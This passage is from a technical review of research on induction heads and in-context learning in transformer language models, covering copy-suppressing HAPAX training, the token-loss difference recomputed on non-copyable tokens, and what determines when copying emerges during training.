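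The sentiment task shows the problem most clearly. The ordinary model scored 64.6% with standard prompts and 2.7% with target exclusion. Under target exclusion, no example may have the correct label, so if that label is "positive", all five examples are labelled "negative", and a model that learns from them is likely to answer "negative" too. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) suggests that models favour the most common label in a prompt because attention to each label's positions adds up, giving frequent labels more influence on the answer. With target exclusion, only wrong labels have this influence. The 2.7% score therefore shows that the prompt misled the model, and is weak evidence about whether the model can recognise sentiment.

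For HAPAX, the bias works in the opposite direction. A model that has learned not to repeat a pair tends to avoid the labels in the examples, which are all wrong under target exclusion. With two labels, it could reach the right answer by elimination without using the text. HAPAX's accuracy on sentiment rose from 17.4% to 36.8%, even though the examples now gave less information about the task. In a larger pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, HAPAX's accuracy rose much more, from 28.8% to 86.7% on sentiment and from 17.0% to 44.3% on multiple-choice commonsense questions.

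Standard prompts favour a model that copies, while target exclusion favours one that avoids copying. The best evidence therefore comes from the translation tasks and the four tasks on word forms and meanings, where the condition makes almost no difference because nearly every question has a different answer. Across these 12 tasks, HAPAX averages 17.3% and the ordinary model 13.0%. Part of this advantage may still come from HAPAX being less likely to repeat earlier answers, but there is no sign in these results that suppressing copying harmed abstractive learning.

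HAPAX had one clear loss that exclusion cannot explain, on the task of putting a whole word into capitals. It scored 59.0% and the ordinary model 78.2% in both conditions. The answer contains the same letters as the prompt, so this task may be closer to copying than the other abstractive tasks are.

Şahin and colleagues also compared when the ability appeared in the two models. With target exclusion, both models' accuracy began to rise at similar points in training. In two further pairs of runs, both models stayed below 3% until step 3,000, or about 6.3 billion tokens, and then improved together. The ordinary model learned to repeat random sequences before it improved on other tasks, which would be expected if learning to copy helped it learn those tasks. But HAPAX improved at about the same time without the earlier surge in copying or a jump in the token-loss difference.

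### The heads that formed anyway

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. Their scores rose sharply early in training and then declined. In the HAPAX model, only one head ever exceeded 0.8, and prefix matching emerged gradually over about 1,800 steps.

Many of the remaining heads attended to the right position but didn't copy from it. Şahin and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model and disabled them one at a time on the random sequences. They used mean ablation, with averages from 10,000 training texts, and applied it only at the last position to avoid disrupting the previous-token heads. Six of the ten heads in HAPAX lowered the probability of the correct next token, compared with two in the ordinary model.

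The masking rule counts the loss only where the earlier continuation is wrong, so a head that finds that continuation and lowers its probability improves the prediction. HAPAX therefore discourages copying but can still reward the attention pattern of an induction head.

Şahin and colleagues suggest another reason the pattern survives. Previous-token heads also help with other tasks, such as joining the fragments of words that the vocabulary splits, so they form even when the model gets no credit for copying. Later heads may then match prefixes because the previous-token information is available. To test this, the team chose a layer of the ordinary model at step 5,000 that had a strong previous-token head, with no strong prefix-matching heads in that layer or earlier ones. They inserted the layer's output into the untrained version of the same model and measured the later heads, whose weights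 were still random. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

The heads that responded most were among the five strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of ordinary training. Two of the three strongest in the finished HAPAX model, which had started from the same weights, also responded. So some heads seem to have a slight tendency towards prefix matching from the start. A score of 0.122 is far below 0.8, so this tendency helps explain which heads come to match prefixes, but not how one of them became so strong.

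HAPAX also developed function-vector heads and heads that copy whole concepts. Disabling function-vector heads hurt performance on abstractive tasks more than disabling heads with high prefix-matching scores, in line with what Yin and Steinhardt found in ordinary models.

The models may nevertheless solve the tasks differently. Disabling the two strongest previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero, while the HAPAX models' accuracy fell more gradually as the team disabled more of these heads. Şahin and colleagues take this as a sign that HAPAX spreads the computation over more parts of the model. If so, a model can learn these tasks while relying less than the ordinary model does on previous-token heads, which are part of the induction circuit.

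### Are induction heads still plausible precursors?

Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. The HAPAX results are good evidence against one version of this conjecture, in which function-vector heads can develop only after many strong copying heads have suddenly formed. If that version were true, HAPAX should have learned abstractive tasks much later or much less well than it did.

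It is harder to rule out a weaker version, in which function-vector heads might need only a few heads that attend to what followed a similar token, whether or not those heads copy it. HAPAX still had one head with a prefix-matching score above 0.8 and several weaker ones, and it recovered some ability to repeat random sequences. Induction heads and function-vector heads can both attend to the answers in a few-shot prompt, so a head that first learned this attention pattern to suppress repetition could, in principle, later use it to represent a task. Şahin and colleagues did not report tracking individual heads from one role to the other, so it isn't known whether the function-vector heads in HAPAX began as prefix-matching heads.

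The similar timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because few-shot accuracy depends on factual knowledge as well as on working out the task. If both models acquire the necessary knowledge last, accuracy begins to rise only then, and HAPAX could have learned to work out tasks somewhat later than the ordinary model without any visible delay. This wouldn't affect the finding that HAPAX eventually learned the tasks.

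Some of the comparisons are uninformative because the accuracies are so low. On Japanese words, for example, the ordinary model scored 0.4% and HAPAX 2.3%, so neither could really do the task. But HAPAX scored 76.6% on plurals and 78.2% on past tenses, so those results can't be dismissed for that reason.

The stricter variant's results seem to support the precursor conjecture, because the model that copied least was also the worst at abstractive tasks, averaging 10.9% on standard prompts. However, that model also received no credit for more than half of its training text, which could also explain its low scores. The run with random masking can't distinguish between these explanations, because it masked only 31.7% of tokens and stopped after 5,000 steps. The natural comparison would be a run that randomly masked 52.5% of tokens and continued to the end of training.

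The pattern across tasks suggests that lost practice explains much of the decline. The ordinary model scored 63.9% on plurals and 0.7% on antonyms, while the stricter variant scored 23.4% and 7.3% and was the best of the three models at translation. A general failure to learn from examples would probably have lowered all of these scores. Şahin and colleagues point out that the variant's threshold masks many pairs of similar tokens within a language, while words from different languages rarely have such similar embeddings. The variant also named capitals about as well as the ordinary model (29.1% vs. 29.6%), even though it had lost most of its ability to copy.

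The main comparison uses one training run per method. The significance tests compare two finished models on the same questions, so they account for chance in the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs. Two more pairs of runs, on different hardware and with a different number format, showed the same general pattern. In these runs, the ordinary models had eight and nine heads with prefix-matching scores above 0.8, while the HAPAX models had one and two. The result also held in a larger model. With 2.8 billion parameters and 52.4 billion training tokens, HAPAX averaged 25.2% on standard prompts, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model.

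To rule out the weaker version of the conjecture, researchers would need a model that never develops prefix matching but is large enough to learn tasks from examples. The models Wang and Murfet trained with zero weight on repeated pairs nearly met the first condition. But they had only two layers and 3 million parameters, so they were probably too small for most of these tasks.

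## The score recomputed on tokens that cannot be copied

The HAPAX model learned abstractive tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model, but its token-loss difference never jumped. If copying causes the jump in ordinary training, the jump should disappear when the score excludes every token the model could predict by copying. Şahin and colleagues tested this by recomputing the score on non-copyable positions.

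### How copying alone moves the score

The share of copyable tokens grows along a text because later tokens have more earlier pairs to repeat. To see how this affects the score, suppose that 10% of tokens are copyable at position 50 and 40% at position 500. The loss on non-copyable tokens stays at 4 nats at both positions. The loss on copyable tokens falls from 3 nats to 1 at both positions when the model learns to copy.

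| | Loss at position 50 | Loss at position 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6 | 0.3 |
| After | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 | 0.9 |

The score triples although the model has learned nothing except to copy. It is also positive from the start, even though the model predicts neither kind of token better at position 500 than at position 50. The later position just has more of the easier kind. If c(t) is the copyable share at position t, N the loss on non-copyable tokens and C the loss on copyable ones, then

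token-loss difference = [c(500) − c(50)] × (N − C)

In the example, the bracketed term stays at 0.3 while N − C rises from 1 to 3. The score on non-copyable tokens alone would be 4 − 4 = 0 throughout. In real models, N and C also vary with position, so the formula is a simplification.

The example probably exaggerates the effect. It raises the score by 0.6 nats, while Olsson and colleagues observed a jump of about 0.25 nats. The HAPAX rule masked 31.7% of tokens in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, and the share at position 500 is probably somewhat lower than this average.

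Other work supports the assumption that later positions offer more to copy. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trained models with an extra output component that can copy an earlier token. On documents of 16,000 tokens, the models assigned more probability to copying at later positions. They also found that about 60% of tokens in a collection of educational web pages had already appeared in the same 4,000-token context.

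That figure is based on single tokens, but inductive copying requires a repeated pair. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) therefore uses two measures. Frequency is how often the current token has occurred before, and reliability is how often the token that followed it before follows it again. Their product is the share of tokens that can be copied, so a frequency of 60% and a reliability of 50% would give 30%.

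### Earlier work on repeated pairs

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) had already compared architectures by measuring the loss separately on tokens that completed a pair seen earlier in the context. It compared transformers with designs based on gated convolutions, which need less compute and mostly combine earlier positions with fixed weights rather than weights computed from the text. The paper counted only pairs that had occurred at most 1,250 times in training, which excludes phrases such as "of the" that a model can complete from memory. Tokens completing the remaining pairs made up 6.4% of tokens in the Pile.

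A transformer with 125 million parameters had a loss of 0.77 nats on these tokens and 2.52 on all others. Hyena, a convolutional model with 158 million parameters, had losses of 1.61 and 2.51. The two models predicted the other tokens about equally well. The difference of 0.84 nats on 6.4% of tokens comes to 0.05 nats when averaged over all tokens, which is the entire gap between the models' overall losses of 2.40 and 2.45. Across the convolutional models that Arora and colleagues tested, repeated pairs explained 82% of the gap on average. Averaging the loss over all tokens can therefore make a difference in one ability look like a small difference in general quality.

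*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) found a similar concentration among tokens that models predict easily even though their contexts were rare in training. Of these tokens, 61% completed a pair that had appeared earlier in the same text, compared with 11.2% of other tokens.

A model may predict a repeated pair well for reasons other than copying. To estimate how much the repetition helps, *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) replaces all earlier occurrences of a rare pair with random tokens and measures the loss again. If the loss on the second token of the pair rises from 1 nat to 5, the earlier occurrences had lowered it by 4 nats. Şahin and colleagues' rule has neither this control nor a limit on how common a pair can be, but this matters little for the recomputed score, which only requires that the model cannot predict the remaining tokens by copying.

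### The recomputed score

On all text, the ordinary model's score jumped early in training, while the scores of HAPAX and its stricter variant got worse. In Şahin and colleagues' two additional pairs of runs, the ordinary models' score peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600, after about 3.4 billion tokens, and then stayed at around 0.42. The HAPAX models' score was near zero until step 1,800 and then fell steadily below zero.

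A negative score means the model predicts the 500th token worse than the 50th. HAPAX learns not to complete repeated pairs, so its loss on copyable tokens may exceed its loss on the others. In the formula from the example, if N is 4 nats and C is 5, the score is 0.3 × (4 − 5) = −0.3. More of the later tokens complete repeated pairs, so avoiding repetition raises the average loss most there.

The validation loss, the average loss on text held back from training, measures this damage. At step 5,000 it was 2.67 nats for the ordinary model, 2.70 for the model with random masking and 3.76 for HAPAX. Random masking hid just as many positions but raised the loss by only 0.03 nats, so HAPAX's increase of 1.09 nats must come mainly from which positions it masked. If the whole increase falls on copyable tokens, which make up 31.7% of the validation text, HAPAX's loss on them is about 3.4 nats higher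 than the ordinary model's, corresponding to a probability about 30 times lower for the correct token. This rough estimate suggests that HAPAX has learned to avoid copying, not merely failed to learn it.

Şahin and colleagues then restricted the score to texts where copying could correctly predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts, the ordinary model's score did not jump, and it did not differ significantly from HAPAX's. HAPAX had a lower loss at both positions. The larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, with scores on these texts changing gradually.

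A stricter subset also left out positions where a near-copy could help, using the same similarity threshold of 0.3 as the stricter HAPAX variant. That variant did worse than the other models on all text and on the ordinary non-copyable subset, but its score on the stricter subset rose during training. Şahin and colleagues point out that the meaning of the score depends on the tokens used to compute it.

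Removing the credit for copying during training removes the jump, and so does leaving copyable tokens out of an ordinary model's score. Together, these results are good evidence that most of the jump comes from inductive copying.

### A bias in the non-copyable subset

Whether a position is copyable depends on the token the model has to predict, and this biases the comparison. A model that has learned to copy gives some probability to repeated pairs everywhere, and on the non-copyable subset that probability always goes to a wrong token. The same effect raised the loss on "Potter" after "Mrs" in the *Harry Potter* passage.

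We can estimate how large the bias could be from the shares in the example if we assume that the model has learned how often copying works at each position, but cannot predict when. It gives repeats a probability of 10% at position 50 and 40% at position 500, which leaves 90% and 60% for all other tokens. Compared with a model that gives nothing to repeats, its loss on non-copyable tokens is higher by −ln 0.9 = 0.11 nats at position 50 and by −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats at position 500. Its score on the subset is therefore about 0.4 nats lower. Real models can partly predict when a text will repeat itself, which makes the penalty smaller.

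Learning to copy may thus lower the ordinary model's score on non-copyable tokens just when its overall score jumps. This drop could mask a sudden improvement in some other use of context. HAPAX provides a partial check because its training does not reward copying and does little to encourage predicting repeats. Its score on these tokens does not jump either, so a large hidden improvement is unlikely, unless that improvement depends on learning to copy first.

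The bias also affects the comparison between the two models, because HAPAX has learned that a repeated pair is never the right answer, which is always true on this subset. This helps explain its lower losses there, and since the advantage grows with position, it raises HAPAX's score too. The similar scores therefore don't show that the two models use the rest of the context equally well.

The recomputed score may also describe a somewhat different mix of texts from the original score, because it leaves out any text whose token at position 50 or position 500 is copyable. If 10% of tokens at position 50 and 40% at position 500 are copyable, and the two are independent, 54% of texts remain. Repetitive texts such as computer code and legal documents are probably less likely to remain than essays.

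### Copying improves after the score levels off

Even if the jump in the score records copying, a model can keep learning to copy after the score goes flat, as Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*. They trained models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. Each test prompt contained 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and the model had to produce that sequence's next six tokens.

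The token-loss difference levelled off at 0.5 nats after about 1.85 billion tokens, and the training loss settled after 5 billion. Accuracy on the copying test stayed low until 10 billion tokens and surged at 15 billion. Lv and colleagues compare this delay to "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly starts to perform well on new cases long after fitting its training data.

They infer that copying on ordinary text had already reached its limit when the score levelled off, and that later reductions in the training loss came mostly from other abilities. This fits the HAPAX results. However, the score did not reflect a large later improvement in copying random sequences, presumably because ordinary text rarely requires a model to reproduce long strings of unrelated tokens.

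Part of the surge may come from the scoring, which requires the model to reproduce the whole ending. If a model gets each of the six tokens right with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others, it gets all six right 1.6% of the time. At 0.9 per token, this rises to 53%. A gradual improvement on single tokens could therefore look like a sudden one on whole endings.

Batch size also affected how many tokens the models processed before they could copy. When Lv and colleagues halved and doubled it, basic copying ability appeared after about 38,000 steps in each case. Models with similar training losses could therefore differ widely in how well they copied. Lv and colleagues did not test few-shot tasks because their models were too small to perform them reliably.

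### What the non-copyable tokens still mix together

A token counts as non-copyable as long as it does not complete an exact pair from earlier in the text. Context can still help predict such a token in several other ways, and the recomputed score adds their effects together.

The simplest pattern is the repetition of single tokens. In the sentence about the Dursleys, the second "D" is non-copyable, but a model can still assign a higher probability to a name that has already appeared. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, a word is more likely to occur next the more often it has already appeared. Even a one-layer model, which has no induction heads, can use this pattern.

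A model can also use context to infer what kind of text it is reading. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested this with artificial text and six checkpoints of the language model Pythia-12B. In some texts, tokens were drawn at random according to their overall frequency, and in others, each token depended only on the one before it. Neither kind of text has a topic or a task, but a model can lower its loss by recognising how the text was generated.

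On texts of independent tokens, Pythia-12B gained somewhat from context by step 1,000 (about 2 billion training tokens) and gained more after step 8,000 (about 17 billion). On texts in which each token depended on the one before it, the gain appeared only after step 8,000. Even the ability to adapt to a text's general statistics can therefore develop at different times, depending on the statistics.

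Fuzzy copying also remains in the subset. If an article mentions a minister's resignation and later describes her decision to step down, the earlier phrase helps to predict the later one, although no pair of tokens repeats. Feucht and colleagues found that the heads that copy whole concepts learn to attend to the ends of multi-token words. The stricter subset removes some near-copies, but it can't remove every paraphrase because it compares individual tokens. Arora and colleagues had noted the same limitation in their rule, which detects only exact repeats, although language models often need to recall something similar.

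Learning a task from examples probably contributes very little to either version of the score. Suppose one in 1,000 tokens at position 500 depends on working out a task from earlier examples, and the model suddenly improves by 3 nats on each of them. The score would rise by only 0.003 nats. That would be invisible on a plot with a jump of 0.25 nats, and changes in topic or style could easily hide it on the non-copyable subset. A smooth curve on this subset therefore doesn't show that task learning develops smoothly.

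*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) uses a task in which copying and applying a rule lead to different answers. Each prompt defines word endings, such as "or" for big, "um" for one and "nak" for many, and gives examples with made-up words. The correct form for many big wugs is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending from the example of one big thing answers "wug-or-um".

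In OLMo-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, the copied ending at first influenced the answer more than the word "many" in the question did. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, and accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion. The usual jump in the token-loss difference comes within the first 5 billion tokens. Other forms of task learning may appear much earlier, but neither version of the score would show when this one emerged.

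### Where copying and other learning overlap

A copying component can affect a model's loss even on tokens that cannot be copied. In Godey and Artzi's experiments, adding one also lowered the loss on tokens where the models gave almost no probability to copying. The component gives the training signal another route into the network, bypassing much of the narrow output layer. When Godey and Artzi blocked this route, most of the benefit disappeared. Byte-level models, whose small vocabulary avoids this bottleneck, did not benefit at all.

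The improvement on other tokens therefore seems to come from better training signals, not from using copied information to predict them. This still complicates the use of the subset, because making copying easier to learn can also affect the loss on tokens that no model could copy. The number of induction heads is also an unreliable guide to copying. Models with the extra component copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, but in one test they had only 4 induction heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15.

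The grown and looped models studied by Kapl and colleagues show a similar overlap in few-shot learning. With losses averaged over short windows to smooth out spikes at single positions, both scored higher than the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. However, the looped model, which has fewer distinct weights, had a higher loss overall. The grown model caught up with the ordinary one only at around position 1,000, so its loss was still higher at position 500. Kapl and colleagues therefore also report the early and late losses separately.

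The models with higher scores also did better on some few-shot tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both variants were more accurate than the ordinary model. With eight examples, the grown model was about 7 percentage points ahead, but the looped model's lead had almost disappeared. On a separate set of 19 tasks, the looped model performed about as well as the ordinary one by the end of training. With only three models to compare, this is weak evidence that the score can predict which model will learn better from examples.

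The ablations matter more for the question of whether copying and task learning are separate. Few-shot performance depended more on induction heads in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. This would not happen if induction heads affected only the token-loss difference and function-vector heads affected only few-shot tasks.

The grown model's history suggests how such an overlap could arise. Its 12 strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original four-layer model, 10 of them from just two. After each duplication the copies trained independently, so some may have kept the attention pattern of an induction head while learning other functions. Kapl and colleagues did not test this explanation.

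The largest ablations may also have disabled weaker function-vector heads, because Kapl and colleagues spared only the strongest 2%. But if those heads also ranked highly for prefix matching, then some heads perform both functions, which also counts against a clean separation. Function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot performance in all three models, so the evidence supports a difference in degree.

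## What decides when the jump comes

If the jump comes mostly from the model learning to copy, it should happen once copying helps the model predict the training text and the model has the components that copying requires. The smeared-key experiment showed that changing the architecture can change when the jump happens. Since then, researchers have varied the training text, the context length and the amount of text in each training step, and have tracked what a model learns before it can copy.

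### What a small model learns first

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters through training. They found this order of events:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use position and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
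| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and the token-loss difference rose |

After step 17,000 they found no further significant change.

Models learn simple statistics first because these need little circuitry and improve predictions almost everywhere. A model needs only the current token to predict from token pairs, and by about step 900 its predictions were within 0.3 nats of what a table of pair frequencies could achieve. Copying comes later because it needs the whole induction circuit.

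The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to exchange information between steps 900 and 6,500, before this had any measurable effect on their attention patterns or the model's predictions. The circuit therefore starts to form before the jump, which marks when it starts to work.

### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues did not set the stage boundaries by looking for induction heads. They used the local learning coefficient, a measure of how tightly the loss constrains a model's weights. Take all the weight settings near the current one whose loss is at most ε higher, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. If ε is halved, the volume shrinks. The coefficient λ counts how many times the volume halves when ε halves once, in the limit of very small ε:

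λ = −lim log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)]

Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is w². The loss stays below ε for w between −√ε and √ε. The width of this range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. A low λ therefore means that many changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same, and in this sense the model is simple.

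Nobody can compute this volume directly for a real network. Hoogland and colleagues instead moved the weights at random around each checkpoint, with a pull towards low loss, and recorded how far the loss rose on average. A smaller rise means a lower coefficient λ. Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model partway through training has not reached, but the estimates were stable.

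The idea of stages comes from Bayesian statistics, where the favoured solution after n observations is roughly the one with the smallest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

Bayesian inference favors a simple solution when there is little data, but can switch to a more complex one that predicts better as the data grow. If the complex solution's loss is 0.01 nats lower and its coefficient is 10 higher, the switch comes when 0.01 × n exceeds 10 × ln n, at about n = 9,100 observations. The switch can be sudden even though the data grow steadily. Hoogland and colleagues use this as an analogy, because ordinary training is not Bayesian inference. They plotted the coefficient over training and placed a boundary at each plateau.

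Most of the resulting stages matched changes in what the model could do, which is good evidence that the stages aren't just a product of the chosen tests. But between steps 6,500 and 8,500 the coefficient fell, so the model became simpler while its previous-token heads were forming, and Hoogland and colleagues could not say why. The coefficient also can't explain why induction heads formed around step 8,500 rather than step 2,000 or 50,000. Other runs of the same model gave similar stages, but Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other models go through the same ones.

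### An equation for the date

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Wilcox and Nathan Schneider looked for a formula to predict, before training starts, when induction heads will emerge. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B (the number of sequences in each update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence). At each checkpoint they recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head. They then fitted three straight lines to the curve of these scores, for the flat start, the rise and the final plateau, and defined the emergence point as where the rise begins.

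Together with six Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters, this gave 35 models and the following fit:

updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Each update processes B × C tokens, so

tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The Pythia models have a batch size B of 1,024 and a context length C of 2,048 tokens. Since e^13.26 is about 574,000, B^0.37 is 13 and C^0.62 is 113, induction heads should begin to form after 574,000/(13 × 113), or about 390 steps. At 2.1 million tokens per step, that is 0.82 billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads in Pythia near step 1,000, but they used only eight checkpoints, and the equation predicts when the heads begin to form. The equation was fitted partly to data from the Pythia models, so they are not an independent test of it.

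Aoyama and colleagues ran six of their settings three times each. The table compares the equation's predictions with the geometric mean of the three runs.

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Observed tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 |
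| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 130 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 430 |

When the batch size doubles, induction heads are predicted to appear after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Two training runs can therefore differ twentyfold in the tokens they need before the heads appear, even on the same kind of text.

The predictions are within a factor of about 1.6 of the observed values in these settings. They are worst for the longest context. The equation predicted that going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens would reduce the number of updates by 35%, but the reduction was only 11%. The reported correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates the equation's accuracy, because both counts rise with the number of tokens per update. The test on models left out of the fit is a better guide. In that test, the equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the logarithm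 of the number of updates.

Model size had no detectable effect on when the jump came. Given the uncertainty, the timing could still differ almost twofold between the smallest and largest models, but that is small compared with the 140-fold difference in parameters. Copying would explain this result well, because a small model can detect a repeated name as easily as a large one can, and two layers are enough to use it. An ability that depended on a lot of stored knowledge would probably develop at different times in models of such different sizes.

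The equation does not predict when few-shot learning emerges, which Aoyama and colleagues did not test. Şahin and colleagues trained their models with Pythia's settings, for which the equation predicts that induction heads appear from about step 390. In two pairs of their runs, however, accuracy on abstractive tasks began to rise only around step 3,000, so the onset of copying would have been a poor guide to when this accuracy improved.

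### How often pairs repeat, and how reliably

Context size also affected how steeply the prefix-matching score rose. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads did not form. Such short passages rarely repeat a pair of tokens, so Aoyama and colleagues tested repetition separately. They fixed the context at 64 tokens and varied the share of passages containing a repeated pair from 30% to 100%. With more repetition, the score rose faster and ended higher, while at 30% no induction heads formed.

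The start of the rise did not move significantly, so they concluded that repetition affects the slope of the rise but not when it starts. The evidence that repetition has no effect on the start is weak, because only seven models formed induction heads, and in those seven the rise tended to start earlier with more repetition.

For finer control, they used how often tokens recur (frequency) and how often a recurring token is followed by the same token as before (reliability). In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 40%. Two of these four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 50%.

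They trained 60 models on artificial text, drawing each token according to the pair frequencies of web pages while imposing a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of every sequence. Induction heads formed above a boundary that is approximately

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, the reliability has to be about 37% if 10% of tokens recur, but 20% is enough if half of them do. Reliability matters more than frequency. A text with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90% has as many repeated pairs as one with a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, but only the first produced induction heads. In the second text, a model that always copied would be wrong nine times out of ten. HAPAX masking in effect sets the reliability to zero.

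The boundary is not a reliable guide to real text. In 64-token passages of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 17% and the average reliability only 7%. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of about 30% for induction heads to form, yet models trained on such passages formed them. Every token in the artificial text was equally likely to repeat, whereas in real text names and technical terms probably repeat far more reliably than common words, so a model can learn to copy in those cases even if copying fails on average.

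A last set of experiments used text generated from artificial rules to test which other properties matter. Even with frequency and reliability both at 90%, heads reached a high prefix-matching score only when each token also influenced the next in the underlying rules. With both at 10%, no head did under any rules. Near the boundary, at 10% and 30%, induction heads formed only when the tokens fell into categories with similar behaviour and a few tokens were very common while most were rare, as in natural language.

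However, prefix matching missed some of the copying, as it had in Şahin and colleagues' penalty experiments. It stayed low in some highly repetitive texts with no dependence between neighbouring tokens, even though other measures showed that the model had learned to copy.

### Why copying takes off suddenly

Repetition makes copying useful to a model but does not explain why the ability appears so abruptly. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a toy model that receives T random vectors and must output a fixed transformation of the last one. The model has to learn both which vector to attend to and how to transform it. At first it attends equally to all T vectors, so the relevant one makes up only 1/T of the transformation's input, and the model learns the transformation slowly. Training does not push attention toward the right vector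 until the transformation has begun to work. Once both have improved a little, each speeds up the other, and the loss falls sharply after a long plateau.

The duration of the plateau in the toy model is roughly proportional to T × √d, where d is the length of the vectors. If the relevant vector appears k times in the context, the plateau is about k times shorter, because even untrained attention gives that vector a larger share of the total weight.

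Zucchet and colleagues then trained small transformers on a task that an induction head can solve. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens, such as "K R, Z Y, M A", and then gives the first member of one pair. For "Z", the answer is "Y". The time needed to reach 5% accuracy was approximately

time = 0.55 × V^0.79 × N^2.25

where V is the number of different tokens and N the number of pairs. Doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau almost five times as long, while doubling the vocabulary lengthens it by about 70%. Their guess is that N has such a large exponent because two layers have to learn where to attend, and each depends on the other.

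Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved a similar result for a simplified two-layer transformer, which sees N items with their labels and has to give the label of one of them. Under their assumptions, 19 numbers describe everything training can change in the weights, and only three of these matter for the induction head. They emerge in a fixed order:

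1. **The output.** Untrained attention returns an average of the whole context, and the correct label makes up a share of about 1/N. The output layer learns to pass labels on, which takes a time proportional to N.
2. **The match.** The second layer learns to find the label whose item matches the question. The untrained first layer gives each label only a faint trace of its item, so the learning signal is proportional to 1/N² and this step takes a time proportional to N².
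3. **The previous item.** The first layer now has a strong signal and quickly learns to attend from each label to the item before it.

The total time therefore grows with the square of the number of pairs. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that only the three numbers can change, and that the question is always about the last pair. When Muşat and colleagues trained the model with all 19 numbers, those three numbers developed in much the same way.

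This order differs from the one in the small language model, where previous-token heads formed before induction heads. The difference probably arises because previous-token heads have other uses in ordinary text but none in the minimal task. A language model may therefore have part of the circuit before copying starts to reduce the loss, which would make the jump come sooner.

The two theories also seem to contradict the equation. They predict that longer contexts delay copying, but in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* copying appeared after fewer updates when contexts were longer. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context in natural text adds tokens to each update and contains more repeated pairs, but also makes the right earlier token harder to find. The artificial tasks isolate this last effect, while in natural text the other two seem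 to outweigh it up to a point. At the longest contexts the team saw signs of a reversal, but could not establish the cause.

### Giving repeated text more or less weight

Directly changing the amount of repetition is a better test of whether it determines when the jump comes. When Zucchet and colleagues included the relevant pair several times in a context, their transformers learned the recall task up to four times as fast, even though the test sequences contained no repetition. Showing a few tokens more often across the whole training set roughly doubled the learning speed. With too much repetition, however, the models learned the wrong rule. If the relevant pair appears at least twice, a model can often succeed by naming the most frequent answer, but this strategy fails when every pair appears once.

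In a similar experiment with natural text, Wang and Murfet varied the loss weight of the tokens most closely linked to the induction circuit. Besides the runs in which these tokens had zero weight, they trained models in which the tokens counted double or fourfold. Induction heads formed sooner in these models and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Ordinary runs usually produced one induction head and sometimes two, while runs with fourfold weight often produced three.

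All conditions used the same kind of training text and differed only in how much certain tokens counted toward the loss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the reward for copying helps determine when the jump comes. The manipulation was not perfectly selective, though, because setting the weight of these tokens to zero also changed how the heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

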